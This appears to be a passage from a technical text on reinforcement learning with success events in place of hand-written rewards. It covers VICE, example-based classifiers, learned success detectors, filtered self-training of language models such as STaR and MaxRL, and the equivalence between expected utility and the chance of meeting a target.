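In the methods so far, the designer can name the desired outcome as a state, such as a position on a map. "The room is clean" cannot be named this way, because a room can be clean in many different arrangements. A robot that sees the room only through a camera needs a model that recognises the clean ones. Fu and colleagues proposed variational inverse control with events (VICE) in 2018 for outcomes of this kind. The designer chooses an event and when or how often it should happen, and the agent can learn from examples how probable the event is in each state.

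### Every step, one step, or at least once

Let e = 1 at a step if the event happens there, with probability p(e = 1 | s, a). VICE offers three queries, which are different things to condition on:

- The event happens at every step. This suits continuing tasks such as balancing on a unicycle.
- The event happens at one given step, for example at the end of the run.
- The event happens at least once before the run ends.

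Conditioning on the event at every step gives the same equations as the optimality variables, with log p(e = 1 | s, a) as the reward. If we condition on the event only at one given step, the reward appears only at that step.

The "at least once" query needs a new recursion. Let β(s, a) be the probability that the event happens now or later. Either it happens now, or it doesn't happen now and happens later. The model assumes that, given the current state and action, whether the event happens now is independent of what follows, so the probabilities multiply:

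β(s, a) = p(e = 1 | s, a) + p(e = 0 | s, a) × the average of β(s′)

At the last step, only the first term remains. As before, β(s′) is an average over the action prior, and the logarithm of β(s, a) is used as Q(s, a).

The choice of query can change which of two runs is preferred. Suppose the event has probability 0.5 at each of two steps in the first run, and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 in the second. The event happens at both steps with probability 0.25 in the first run and 0.09 in the second, but it happens at least once with probability 0.75 in the first and 0.91 in the second.

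The independence assumption suits an event that has a fresh chance of happening at each step, but not uncertainty about a fixed fact. If a robot is 30% sure that a room is clean and stands still for ten steps, the recursion gives a 97% probability that the room was clean at least once, although nothing has changed. The resulting policy also keeps trying to cause the event after it has probably happened. Fu and colleagues show how to prevent this by tracking the probability that the event has already happened.

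The recursion above conditions exactly on success, so it assumes that random transitions will turn out favourably. Fu and colleagues therefore also derive a variational version. It applies the same recursion along each run without averaging over next states, and maximises the average logarithm of the result. This brings back the excessive caution described earlier.

In one task, HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, had to reach a goal position. Its closest approach to the goal was 0.97 with the "at least once" query and 2.01 with "at every step", while the average distances were almost equal, at 1.35 and 1.33. The closest approach can't be larger than the average of the same distances, so 2.01 and 1.33 must describe different things or one of them is wrong. In a second task, a robot arm threw a block at a target. The closest approach was again smaller with "at least once", at 0.25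 compared with 0.36, but both figures varied by about 0.2 across five trials.

Neither comparison involved a real event. To study the queries in isolation, Fu and colleagues set the runner's event probabilities by hand as exp(−distance to the goal), so data from its runs could not prove them wrong. The logarithm of these probabilities is the usual hand-written distance reward, which illustrates their concession that any reward can be treated as the log-probability of some event. Since the agent never has to observe the event, the algorithm works the same way whether the event is real or invented.

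### Training the classifier against the policy

The simplest way to learn event probabilities is to collect example states in which the event happened, add states that a random policy visited, and train a success classifier to tell them apart. Its output then serves as the reward. When the policy improves and reaches states unlike any in the training data, the classifier may give some of them unjustified high scores.

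VICE keeps retraining the classifier. In each round, the agent runs its current policy and labels everything it did as negative. It trains the classifier to separate these negatives from the user's examples, and then improves the policy against the new classifier. The classifier's output has a fixed form:

D(s, a) = p(e = 1 | s, a) / (p(e = 1 | s, a) + π(a | s))

The odds D / (1 − D) are therefore p(e = 1 | s, a) / π(a | s), and their logarithm, log p(e = 1 | s, a) − log π(a | s), is the reward. The first term is the event's log-probability, and the second, averaged over the policy's actions, is the policy's entropy. For the "at every step" query, this reward therefore gives the objective of variational control with a uniform action prior.

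The learned p(e = 1 | s, a) is probably not the probability of success, because the negatives include the policy's own successes. If the policy matched the examples perfectly, the best classifier would score every state and action one half, even though all were successes. Training also determines the event probabilities only up to a constant factor, but the "at least once" query depends on their actual size. Fu and colleagues acknowledge a further bias in an appendix. Their derivation requires negatives from the states the action prior would visit, but the algorithm takes them from the states the current policy visits.

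VICE was tested on three simulated tasks. A point had to cross a small maze, the simulated ant had to crawl to a place 3 metres away, and a robot arm ("Pusher") had to push a cylinder to a target. The agent saw the maze and the pushing task through camera images. Users supplied 1,000, 500 and 10,000 examples for the three tasks, respectively. For comparison, one agent used a fixed classifier, and another received the true signal, which was 1 inside a goal region and 0 elsewhere. The table gives the final distance to the goal, averaged over five trials.

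| Task | Query | Fixed classifier | VICE | True yes/no signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Every step | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Maze | At least once | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Ant | Every step | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Ant | At least once | 3.93 | 0.62 | 1.01 |
| Pusher | Every step | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Pusher | At least once | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

With the fixed classifier, the ant hardly got closer to its goal under one query and ended up farther away under the other, so retraining matters. The choice of query made little difference to VICE here.

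### How a learned score can beat the event

On the ant and pushing tasks, VICE also beat the true signal, which seems odd because that signal is the event itself. A perfect classifier of "inside the goal region" would output exactly the same ones and zeros, so VICE's advantage can't have come from detecting success more accurately.

VICE must have outperformed the true signal because of how it scored failures. The true signal is 0 for every failure, so an agent that has never reached the goal region has nothing to learn from. A neural network's score usually changes gradually between the negatives and the examples, so the agent can learn which failures came closer. The maze results fit this explanation. With the true signal, the final distance was 0.11 in every trial or close to it, so the agent evidently had no trouble finding the goal, and VICE did worse. On the pushing task, VICE performed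 about as well as a hand-written reward based on the distances from arm to block and from block to target.

The pushing result is more reliable than the ant result, with spreads of 0.01 and 0.03 under the "at every step" query. The ant's true-signal result has a spread of 1.35 around an average of 1.61, so some runs probably reached the goal while others made little progress.

If we read the learned score as the probability that the event is happening now, it was therefore useful because of an error. Some ways of adding guidance to a reward provably leave the best policy unchanged, but a learned classifier has no such guarantee, so a policy that maximises its score may not be the one that succeeds most often. The score did lead agents towards the goal in these tests, but the experimenters could check this only because they knew where the goal was.

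In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) compared graded and yes/no scores more directly. They trained one model to predict from video whether a simulated robot arm had succeeded, and others to predict how far it had got, either on a continuous scale or in five levels. They then used each model's predictions as rewards. Both progress scores worked nearly as well as the true success signal, while the learned success score did much worse. No learned score beat the true signal, probably because the policies had already learned from demonstrations, so there were successes to reward from early on.

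### Predicting success that comes later

A graded score can be correct if it's the probability of succeeding later. A robot halfway to its dock may have a 60% chance of arriving, and anyone with enough records of similar trips can check that figure.

Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, estimate this kind of probability with a method called recursive classification of examples. Their classifier separates states and actions that lead to success at a random future time from states and actions drawn at random from the agent's records. With suitable weights, its odds equal the probability of success at that time and satisfy

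odds(s, a) = (1 − γ) × p(e = 1 | s) + γ × the average of odds(s′, a′)

This is the recursion for discounted occupancy, with "this state is a success" in place of "this state is the goal".

The agent has no record of which actions led to success, so the classifier learns partly from its own predictions. The weights are the same as in C-learning, but success examples replace the actual next states. Predictions of success then spread backwards from these examples to earlier states. In problems with finitely many states, the expected updates match those of ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward (1 − γ) × p(e = 1 | s), though the algorithm never computes that reward.

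Eysenbach and colleagues tested the method on seven simulated manipulation tasks with 200 success examples each. It beat VICE and five other methods on all seven, and was the only one to make any progress on picking an object from a bin or hammering a nail. In another test, it learned from images to reach for an object whose size kept changing, so the agent could never reproduce its examples exactly. But they report that the classifier's predictions are not well calibrated, so a predicted 60% chance of success would need checking.

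They also identify a problem that affects every method that learns from success examples. Suppose a user supplies 100 photographs of robots that are charging, 50 parked forwards and 50 parked backwards. If robots had parked forwards 50 times and backwards 500 times, parking forwards always worked and parking backwards worked 10% of the time. If the numbers of attempts were the other way round, so were the success rates. The photographs would be the same in both cases. In general,

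p(success | s) = p(s | success) × p(success) / p(s)

and the examples supply only p(s | success).

We have to assume some p(s), which is how often the user visited each state. The usual assumption is that the user visited each state as often as it occurs in the agent's records. According to Eysenbach and colleagues, earlier work including VICE makes this assumption without stating it. The assumption can distort the task. For example, a person who tidies a room may put most things on a shelf at eye level, while the robot's records come mostly from low shelves. The robot would then infer that high shelves are more satisfactory, although they may be much harder for it to reach.

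The alternative is to assume the worst about p(s). The agent then tries to reach many of the success examples instead of only the easiest, so that its policy still works if some examples are mislabelled. Whether things are tidy is a fact either way, but the probability the robot acts on depends partly on which assumption the designer chose.

### Asking a person

Labels can supply some of the information that success examples leave out, because a person who labels a state decides whether the event happened there. Nobody can label all of the tens of thousands of images in a training run, so Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, ask for only 25 to 75 labels per run and choose the images carefully.

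At regular intervals, the robot shows a person the image with the highest predicted probability of success since the last question. If the person labels it a success, it joins the success examples; otherwise it needs no special treatment, because VICE already uses all of the robot's experience as negatives. The method asks about high-scoring images because the policy learns to reach states with high scores, so the harmful errors are failures that the classifier labels as successes. Asking about the images where the classifier is least certain is a common strategy, but it worked poorly in the experiments.

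Singh and colleagues also smooth the classifier by training it on blends of two images, with the labels blended in the same proportions. A blend of 70% success and 30% failure gets the label 0.7, though no such state exists in the world. They do this because a sharp boundary between success and failure would give the robot as little guidance as the true yes/no signal.

A real robot arm was trained from camera images to push a mug onto a coaster, drape a cloth over a box, and insert a book into a shelf. It started with 80 success examples for each task and practised for between 90 minutes and four hours. VICE with human labels succeeded in all ten trials of each task, whereas a fixed classifier never succeeded. Without the labels, VICE had success rates of 0%, 100% and 60% on the three tasks, respectively. With the labels but without VICE's automatic negatives, the rates were 60%, 100% and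 0%. Ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate of about 75%, but the gap between VICE with labels and the fixed classifier is far too large to be due to chance.

A success classifier can accept more than one outcome as success. In the shelf task, there were several empty slots and the robot usually chose the nearest, whereas a single goal image would have specified one slot. In the cloth task, when the researchers tried a hand-written reward for moving the gripper to the right place, the gripper got there but the cloth didn't end up on the box.

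### States that nobody has judged

Even when some states are labeled, most of those a robot might visit are not. *MURAL* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) shows that in a two-dimensional maze, an ordinary classifier, when fully trained, draws a sharp boundary somewhere between the negatives and the examples of success, which leaves the reward nearly flat wherever the agent has been. It also shows that common ways of smoothing the boundary can create false peaks in the reward that draw the agent to dead ends.

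MURAL makes the classifier's score depend on how much evidence there is about a state. The method calls for fitting the classifier twice for each state, once with that state added to the data as a success and once with it added as a failure. If both labels fit easily, the data don't settle whether the state is a success, and the score is close to one half. If one label fits the data much worse, the score moves towards the other. Doing this for every state would take far too long, so MURAL trains a network in advance that can adjust to each added label in a single step.

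When every state has its own independent parameter, the score has an exact formula:

(G + 1) / (N + G + 2)

Here G is the number of times the state appears among the success examples, and N is the number of times the policy has visited it. A state with no success examples scores 1/2 before the policy has visited it and 1/100 after 98 visits. The score therefore works as an exploration bonus, a reward for reaching states the policy has rarely visited.

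The formula also shows how far such a score can be from a success rate. A state with ten success examples and 1,000 visits scores 11/1,012, or about 1%, even if the agent succeeded on every visit, because visits count as failures. (In practice, the algorithm balances the numbers of positives and negatives, which changes the figures, but visits still count against a state.)

Li and colleagues compared MURAL with VICE and several exploration methods on seven simulated tasks, including two mazes, lifting a ball and repositioning an object with a robotic hand. MURAL generally learned faster than VICE and did at least as well as a hand-written distance reward. With a neural network, the classifier generalizes across similar states, so unfamiliar states that resemble successes score higher than other unfamiliar states. This seems to matter a good deal, because performance was poor when the researchers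 removed the success examples from the uncertainty-aware part and used it only as an exploration bonus.

### Vision-language models as judges

All of these classifiers are trained from scratch for each task. Since about 2023, robotics researchers have increasingly used vision-language models instead. These models answer text questions about images or video, so the same model can judge whether a robot folded a towel or closed a drawer. Graesser and Xu (2026) explain in *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* that a robot can use the answer to decide whether to retry or move on to the next stage of its plan.

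Researchers usually report balanced accuracy, which averages the share of successes and the share of failures that a model classifies correctly. Guessing gives 50%. Models often do well on the kind of recordings their developers worked with and much worse elsewhere:

| Detector | Recordings | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | One set of robot recordings | 89% |
| GPT-4o | Average over 13 sources | 69% |
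| Guardian | Its own household test set | 85% |
| Guardian | Average over 13 sources | 63% |
| RoboJev | Familiar type of robot | 95% |
| RoboJev | Unfamiliar laboratories and robots | 78% |

The 89% comes from a 2025 study of simulated robot worlds. In *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) trained a detector of the same name on failures they had made by altering successful recordings. The averages come from *FailBench*, in which Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) tested 13 detectors on 2,197 attempts. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 77%. All five detectors trained specifically to spot robot failures scored below the general models they were built from, although the difference was tiny for two of them, including Guardian. One of the five had a published accuracy of 81%, but it classified almost every attempt as a failure, and 80% of the cases in its original test were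 failures.

Navasardyan and colleagues found that accuracy depended mostly on the visual evidence needed to judge success. The models did well when the outcome was clear from which object had moved. On assembly tasks, where success may depend on whether a part sits fully in its slot, none exceeded 60%. The models tended to label doubtful cases as successes. In one recording, a robot drops an apple on the way to a bowl, but the model's reasoning describes the apple as clearly visible inside the bowl. Cropping the video to the relevant area raised the best model's average by about two percentage points.

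Newer models have improved on this, at least in familiar settings. Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, reports 95.2% for a detector trained partly on the same type of robot and 93.3% for GPT-6 Astra, which was given fewer images and had no such training. The difference is within the margin of error. On unfamiliar laboratories and robots, RoboJev scored 78.2%, slightly below the 79.4% of the model it came from. The average gap between its predicted probabilities and the observed frequencies also grew, from 3 to 15 percentage points.

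A success detector with 78% accuracy is of limited use while a robot is still learning, because most attempts fail. Suppose the robot succeeds in 100 of 1,000 attempts, and the detector is right about 78% of successes and 78% of failures. The detector then labels 78 successes and 198 failures as successes, so a policy that imitates the attempts labeled as successes mostly imitates failures. At 95% accuracy, it labels 95 successes and 45 failures as successes. Both results could get worse if the policy learns to exploit the detector's mistakes.

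A detector can still be accurate enough to train a robot. Across versions of their reward model, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between the accuracy of the rewards and the performance of the resulting policies. Real robots trained with their model succeeded more often than those trained with Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, though human-provided rewards worked better than either. A little human help with a new task also helps a lot. In *Event2Reward* (2026), a person spends about a minute marking events on five imperfect attempts at each task. After 30 minutes of training, real robots succeeded at precise insertion 60.0% of the time, compared with 37.8% for the strongest earlier learned reward.

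Judging progress seems harder than spotting a particular moment, though progress scores can make better rewards. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report 91.3% accuracy at finding the moment when something happens, such as when to stop pouring coffee, and 57.4% at sorting video frames into five levels of progress. The figures are not directly comparable because the tests differ and guessing among five levels would be right only about 20% of the time.

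Even a person can't always tell whether an attempt succeeded. Of 200 videos that Chen took from public collections, the human judge could not classify 65 as success or failure, and the accuracy figures exclude them. When people grade attempts on a scale, someone also has to decide which grades count as success. Navasardyan and colleagues count ratings from 2 to 9 as success in one of their sources. In another, they count only the top score of 5 and exclude attempts that scored 4 because they consider them too ambiguous.

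## Training on recorded successes

Checkers can also judge attempts after they are over. The agent then trains on the successful attempts by imitating their actions. This doesn't require assuming success, because every attempt used for training actually succeeded.

Suppose the robot with two routes to its dock has made 1,000 trips, half by each route. Each time, someone waited long enough for either route and then checked whether the robot had reached the dock. The long route succeeded on 450 trips and the short one on 300. Of the 750 successful trips, 60% took the long route, so a policy that imitates them takes it 60% of the time. This matches the earlier answer from Bayes' rule, but counting successful trips doesn't require knowing the arrival probabilities.

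In general, imitating the successes moves the policy to p(a | s, success), with the old policy as the action prior. This multiplies each action's old probability by its success rate divided by the average success rate in that state.

### Why repeating it works

After one round, the robot's success rate rises from 75% to 78%. If it keeps making new trips and imitating the successes, the odds that it takes the long route grow by half each round. The robot takes the long route 69% of the time after two rounds and 98% after ten.

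The proof that such updates help goes back to *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1997). It concerns a procedure that Hinton proposed in 1989 for problems with a single choice rather than a sequence. The procedure can change a policy a great deal in one step, so the usual argument for small gradient steps doesn't apply. Dayan and Hinton mapped the procedure to expectation-maximisation and showed when it is guaranteed to raise the average payoff, which is the success rate if each attempt scores 1 or 0.

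The argument also works for sequences of actions. The old and new policies face the same dynamics, which cancel when we compare how probable a run is under each. Therefore

new success rate / old success rate = the average of (new probability of the run's actions / old probability of the run's actions)

where the average is over the old policy's successful runs. The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms, so

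log(new success rate) − log(old success rate) ≥ the average of log(new probability / old probability).

Imitating the successful runs maximizes the right-hand side of the inequality. Keeping the current policy would make that side zero, so its maximum is at least zero and the success rate can't fall. The inequality holds even though some of the recorded successes were partly due to luck. The 2006 planner made the same update using a model instead of recorded runs.

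*Reinforcement learning by reward-weighted regression for operational space control* (2007) generalises Dayan and Hinton's method for use on robots. The robot learns to imitate its own attempts, weighting each by its reward. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the robot again trains only on its successes.

### What one round achieves

The inequality doesn't determine how much a round improves the success rate. Russo answers this by showing that a round solves an optimisation problem: it gives the largest improvement among policies within a certain distance of the old one, to a first approximation that ignores the change in which states the agent visits. The distance is the chi-squared divergence, the average of (new probability / old probability − 1)² over the old policy's actions, with more weight on states that successful runs visit often.

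Many algorithms limit how far a policy may move, using a limit chosen by the designer. When training on recorded successes, the limit is instead determined by the data, through a quantity that Russo calls action-influence. This is the variance of the success probability across the old policy's actions, divided by the square of its average. At every state, action-influence equals both the chi-squared divergence between the new and old policies and the relative gain from changing the policy at that state.

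For the two routes, the success probabilities average 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.15, so action-influence is (0.15 / 0.75)², or 0.04. The success rate therefore rises by 4%, from 0.75 to 0.78. For the slot machine with two nearly equal arms, action-influence is only 0.0001.

In problems with many steps, the success rate from any state rises by at least this proportion. Developers can therefore test a round by comparing the old and new policies on the successful runs they already have. If the two policies hardly differ, the round has achieved little.

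The method limits how much each round can raise a rare action's probability. No action can succeed more than 100% of the time, so if half of all attempts succeed, a round can at most double an action's probability. An action that the old policy never takes stays at zero. If an action has a prior probability of 1 in 10,000, a limit of 1 on the KL divergence would let a policy take it about 16% of the time, but the same limit on the chi-squared divergence would allow only about 1%. Russo warns that repeated rounds could stall if the policy settles on a few actions, since nothing forces it to explore.

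The guarantee also assumes perfect imitation. For text generation, where the dynamics are deterministic, Russo bounds the error in the success rate by √(Δ/2), where Δ is the excess imitation loss over a whole run. Even an excess loss of 0.02 could lower the success rate by ten percentage points. In random environments the bound is looser, because the successful runs may have visited states that the new policy seldom reaches.

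If developers take only one small training step before collecting new runs, the method becomes REINFORCE, the basic algorithm for improving a policy by following the slope of its expected reward. Taking many steps on the same runs moves the policy towards the one conditioned on success, and makes sense when new runs take a lot of time or money to collect.

Many other algorithms also train by weighted imitation, but they weight each action by exp(estimated value / temperature). With the two routes' chances of arrival as the values, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 raises the long route's probability from 57% to 95%. Conditioning on recorded success has no temperature to set, because the event and the records determine the weights. Russo treats this as a basic difference between the methods. To get a stronger preference, a designer has to run more rounds, which has much the same effect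 as lowering a temperature.

### Checked answers in language models

A language model builds its output from tokens, which are words or parts of words. The state is the text so far, and each new token is an action. The success event may be that the final answer matches a known correct answer, or that a program passes its tests. Apart from checker errors, this event is as real as a robot reaching its dock.

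*STaR* (2022), short for Self-Taught Reasoner, applied this approach to reasoning. A model sees a few worked examples, then writes out reasoning and answers for many problems. The developers keep the reasoning that led to correct answers, train the model on it and repeat. According to *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), the method needs questions and answers but no correct reasoning to copy. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey, describes the gains as comparable to those from fine-tuning a model 30 times larger.

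Success here means a correct answer, so reasoning that reaches the right answer by chance also passes. *STaR* reports this problem for questions that are easy to guess, such as yes/no questions. Suppose 20% of a model's reasoning is sound and always leads to the right answer, while the rest is guessing. On yes/no questions, half the guesses are right, so only a third of the reasoning that passes is sound. If guesses are right only 1% of the time, 96% of the reasoning that passes is sound. The model must also do better than chance before training begins, and GPT-2, an early language model, could not begin to improve this way even on arithmetic.

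When the model gets a problem wrong, *STaR* shows it the correct answer and asks for reasoning that leads to it. This provides examples for harder problems, but these examples are not samples from p(reasoning | question, success), because the model wrote them after seeing the answer.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, use hints of this kind but correct for them. They treat the reasoning, z, as a hidden variable. A second model, q, sees a correct answer and writes reasoning towards it. Training then maximises a lower bound on the log-probability that the original model answers correctly:

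the average of log p(correct | question, z) − the KL divergence of q from the original model's own distribution over z

where the average is over reasoning that q writes. This has the same form as the objective of variational control, but q is only a helper here. The bound is exact when q writes reasoning with the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives for the original model, conditioned on a correct answer.

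In practice, q generates eight responses to each question. Each response's weight depends on how often its reasoning leads to a correct answer and how probable that reasoning would be without the hint. The second factor is extremely noisy over thousands of tokens, so Zhou and colleagues replace it with its geometric mean per token. This introduces some bias, so the weights only approximate Bayes' rule, even though the success event is real.

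A model with four billion parameters, trained on 16,710 mathematics and programming problems, averaged 55.7% on five mathematics tests, compared with 51.4% for ordinary training on the solutions supplied with the problems. Without the hint in q's input, the average was 48.2%, so the gain depended on the hint.

### The average success rate or its logarithm

Pooling successes from many questions gives easy questions more influence. If the model attempts each question equally often, a question it answers correctly 90% of the time supplies nine times as many examples as one it answers correctly 10% of the time. Zhou and colleagues identify this bias towards easier questions in filtered self-training.

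*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) removes the imbalance with a method called MaxRL. The model makes N attempts at each question, and K of them succeed. Standard training adds up the learning signals from the successes and divides by N, whereas MaxRL divides by K. In an example from *ANCORA* (2026), which uses the same training objective, a single success in eight attempts counts eight times as much as it would under REINFORCE.

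Dividing by K changes the objective. If p is the success rate on a question, standard training maximises the average of p over questions, while MaxRL approximately maximises the average of log p. The logarithm can be written as

log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …]

where (1 − p)ᵏ is the probability that k attempts all fail. Standard training uses only the first term, and MaxRL uses the first N. Extra attempts therefore bring the objective closer to log p, as well as making its estimate less noisy.

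The table shows how much weight each objective gives to a small increase in p, relative to standard training. GRPO, a widely used algorithm for training reasoning models, divides by the standard deviation of the scores.

| Success rate on the question | GRPO | MaxRL, 16 attempts | log p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 14.9 | 100 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 8.1 | 10 |
| 50% | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 99% | 10 | 1 | 1 |

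In image classification, where ordinary training can maximise log p directly, MaxRL nearly matched it given enough attempts, while REINFORCE hardly improved from its low starting point. In a maze task with a million mazes, a small model that made 4 attempts per maze with MaxRL beat one that made 128 with standard training. On a fixed set of school mathematics problems, MaxRL improved more slowly at first and overtook the other methods after about 30 passes through the data.

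The largest experiment used models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on about 50,000 mathematics problems. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on four tests. Its main advantage appeared when the models could make many attempts and a perfect checker picked out the correct answers. In that setting, models trained with MaxRL needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer attempts than models trained with GRPO.

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, doubt that the logarithm is special. They show that averaging over the successes for each question leads to log p, while GRPO leads to the arcsine of the square root of p. They see no reason to prefer any such function over p itself. A model that could answer every question correctly every time would be optimal under all of them. They also argue that maximising log p isn't naturally a form of maximum likelihood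 when a question has several correct answers.

The MaxRL experiments answer part of this, since models in practice don't reach certainty on every question, and the objective affects the success probabilities they do reach. The sum of log p over all the questions is also the logarithm of the probability of an event, a perfect score with one attempt at each question, because that probability is the product of p over the questions.

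But a perfect score may not be what the designer wants. Suppose one model has a 50% chance of answering each of ten questions correctly. Another always answers nine correctly and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of answering the tenth correctly. The second model gets about nine right on average and the first only five, but the first is about ten times as likely to get all ten. Maximising log p therefore favours the first model. The designer has to choose between maximising the chance of a perfect score and maximising the average number of correct answers, since the same checked answers can be used for either.

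### Thresholds, fixed and moving

Some outcomes are scores, such as how much faster a program runs after a model rewrites it. The designer must then decide which scores count as successes before training on them.

Russo illustrates the effect of a fixed threshold with 100 slot machines. One pays 0.9 on average, and its payouts are usually close to that. The others average 0.5 but often pay almost 0 or almost 1. If success means a payout above 0.8, the first machine succeeds about 92% of the time and a typical other machine about 30%, so imitating successes favours the first machine. If the threshold is 0.99, the first machine succeeds about 1.5% of the time and a typical other machine about 6%, so imitation favours the others and the average payout falls. Both thresholds define real events, but success at the second is a poor indicator of a machine's average payout.

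A fixed threshold also gives no reason to improve a score that already exceeds it. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by maximising the log-probability of exceeding a threshold, averaged over all thresholds between 0 and 1. In a test on speeding up programs, the best of 1,024 attempts by a model trained this way gave a 7.7-fold speedup, while models trained with GRPO and another standard method ended up copying the original program. The thresholds still need weights. Ramasubramanian and colleagues weight them equally, and prove that any other positive weighting is equivalent to rescaling the reward.

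These thresholds stay fixed as the policy improves, but *Follow the Winners* (de Vries, Lawrence and Dai, 2026) uses one that changes. The method stores recent runs, repeatedly draws a few at random, and trains on the best of each draw. It is designed for agents in live systems, where restarting many attempts from the same situation, as GRPO requires, is often impractical.

If the method draws two runs and keeps one, a run's chance of being kept is the probability that it beats another stored run. A program that doubles the original's speed might win nearly every comparison early in training and lose nearly every one later, though its speed hasn't changed. Each comparison has a factual result, since anyone can check which of two recorded programs was faster. But whether a run wins also depends on what else is in memory, and the designer chooses how many runs to compare and keep, so the event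 is partly invented. De Vries and colleagues derive their method from control as inference by replacing the optimality variable with a ranking.

A moving threshold ensures that there is always a best run to learn from. Because only the order of the scores matters, one enormous score can't dominate training. In a test with occasional extreme payouts, GRPO failed to find the best action, while the ranking method remained stable.

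Rankings also discard information about how much better one run is than another. In another test, the best action had an average reward of 10, while a distracting action had an average reward of 0 and much more noise. With enough noise, the distracting action gets a higher reward than the best one nearly half the time, and the method chooses between them almost at random.

The method scored 35.5% on a test of answering questions with a search tool. Published scores were 33.6% for GRPO and 32.5% for PPO, another standard algorithm, and De Vries and colleagues describe the method as matching both. On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, it also did about as well as GRPO and PPO when it kept the best one or two of every five runs.

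When the method kept the best three of every five runs, the success rate climbed to about 40% and then collapsed. Sokoban runs either solve the puzzle or fail, so when a draw had fewer than three successes, the method kept failures as well. If 40% of the stored runs are successes, about 37% of the runs it keeps are failures. If successes fall to 20%, that figure rises to 67%, so each decline makes the next one more likely. Training only on runs that solved the puzzle would have excluded these failures.

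## The case that the reward has only moved

The sceptical view is that the choices behind even a real, recorded success amount to an unwritten reward. The best argument for it comes from decision theory, where expected utility and the probability of an event are two descriptions of the same number.

### Expected utility as the chance of meeting a target

A utility function u assigns a number to each outcome, and a decision maker who follows it chooses the option with the highest average. Suppose that better outcomes have higher utilities, on a scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. A function that rises from 0 to 1 in this way can also describe a random quantity T, by giving the probability that T is at most x. Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1996), in *Expected Utility Without Utility*, treat T as a target, so that u(x) = P(T ≤ x) is the probability that outcome x is good enough.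 If X is the uncertain outcome of an option and T is independent of it, then

P(X ≥ T) = Σ P(X = x) × P(T ≤ x) = Σ P(X = x) × u(x) = E[u(X)]

where the sums run over all outcomes and E stands for the average. The option with the highest expected utility is therefore also the one most likely to meet the target.

For example, suppose a robot can use a slow dock, which always charges its battery to 50%, or a fast dock, which charges it to 100% half the time and otherwise leaves it empty. If the owner values a charge of x% at √(x/100), the slow dock has an expected utility of 0.71 and the fast dock 0.5. Now suppose the owner has no utility function, but the robot's next job needs an uncertain amount of charge, which is at most x% with probability √(x/100). Half of all jobs then need 25% or less. The robot has enough charge for 71% of jobs with the slow dock and 50% with the fast dock.

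In this translation, caution becomes a belief about the target. An owner whose utility rises in a straight line, like Cooper's rescaled values, has a target equally likely to lie anywhere on the scale and finds the two docks equally good. The owner in the example prefers the safe dock because low targets are more likely. Castagnoli and Li Calzi compare a risk-averse person to someone who believes in Murphy's Law, because the target is most likely to lie among the worst results.

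Bordley and LiCalzi (2000), in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, derive the same result from Savage's axioms, a standard set of consistency rules for choosing under uncertainty. They conclude that if a person's choices satisfy the axioms, nobody can tell whether that person is maximising expected utility or the chance of meeting an uncertain target.

The translation also works in the other direction, because the probability of success is the expected value of a utility that equals 1 for every success and 0 for every failure. Haddawy and Hanks (1998), in *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*, report that two-valued utilities are the only ones for which a higher chance of reaching the goal always means a higher expected utility. Choosing a success event therefore means choosing a coarse utility function.

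### How far the equivalence reaches

The theorem guarantees that a target exists mathematically, but not that anyone could observe it. Castagnoli and Li Calzi suggest that the target T might be what a person would get by opting out of the decision, a survival threshold the person doesn't know exactly, or the result someone in that person's position could fairly expect. They admit that none of these readings completely convinces them.

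Bordley and LiCalzi point out that earlier writers had called utilities "preference probabilities" and kept them apart from real probabilities, because no potentially observable event corresponded to a utility. They propose meeting the target as that event. But their proof draws the target, T, from a probability space that shares no states with the world the decision is about, so nothing that happens in that world can show what the target was. The draw resembles Russo's coin toss. An owner who started from a utility function can't look up how much charge was needed the way an owner with real jobs can.

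When the target is real, the claim that it is independent of the outcome is factual and may be false. Suppose another dock charges the battery to 80% half the time and to 30% otherwise, and jobs need either 25% or 75%, equally often. If charge and need are independent, the robot has enough charge for 75% of jobs. If the demanding jobs all come on days when the dock charges to 80%, it has enough for every job. If they all come on the other days, it has enough for only half. The distribution of charge is the same in all three cases, so no utility function of charge alone can reproduce the three results. Bordley and LiCalzi suggest that stating a separate target for each situation may be easier than working out a situation-dependent utility.

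The translation can also fail when an outcome has several attributes. Suppose a robot delivers letters and parcels, and its owner gives a utility of 0 to delivering neither, 0.8 to delivering either one alone and 1 to delivering both. For these numbers to be probabilities of meeting two targets at once, letters alone would have to be enough on 80% of days, and parcels alone on 80% of days. Both would be true on at least 60% of days, and on those days delivering nothing would meet both targets, yet delivering nothing has a utility of 0. *On Equivalent Target-Oriented Formulations for Multiattribute Utility* proves that some utilities over several attributes cannot be written as the probability of meeting all the targets at once, and that some cannot be written in terms of targets at all, although certain well-known classes can.

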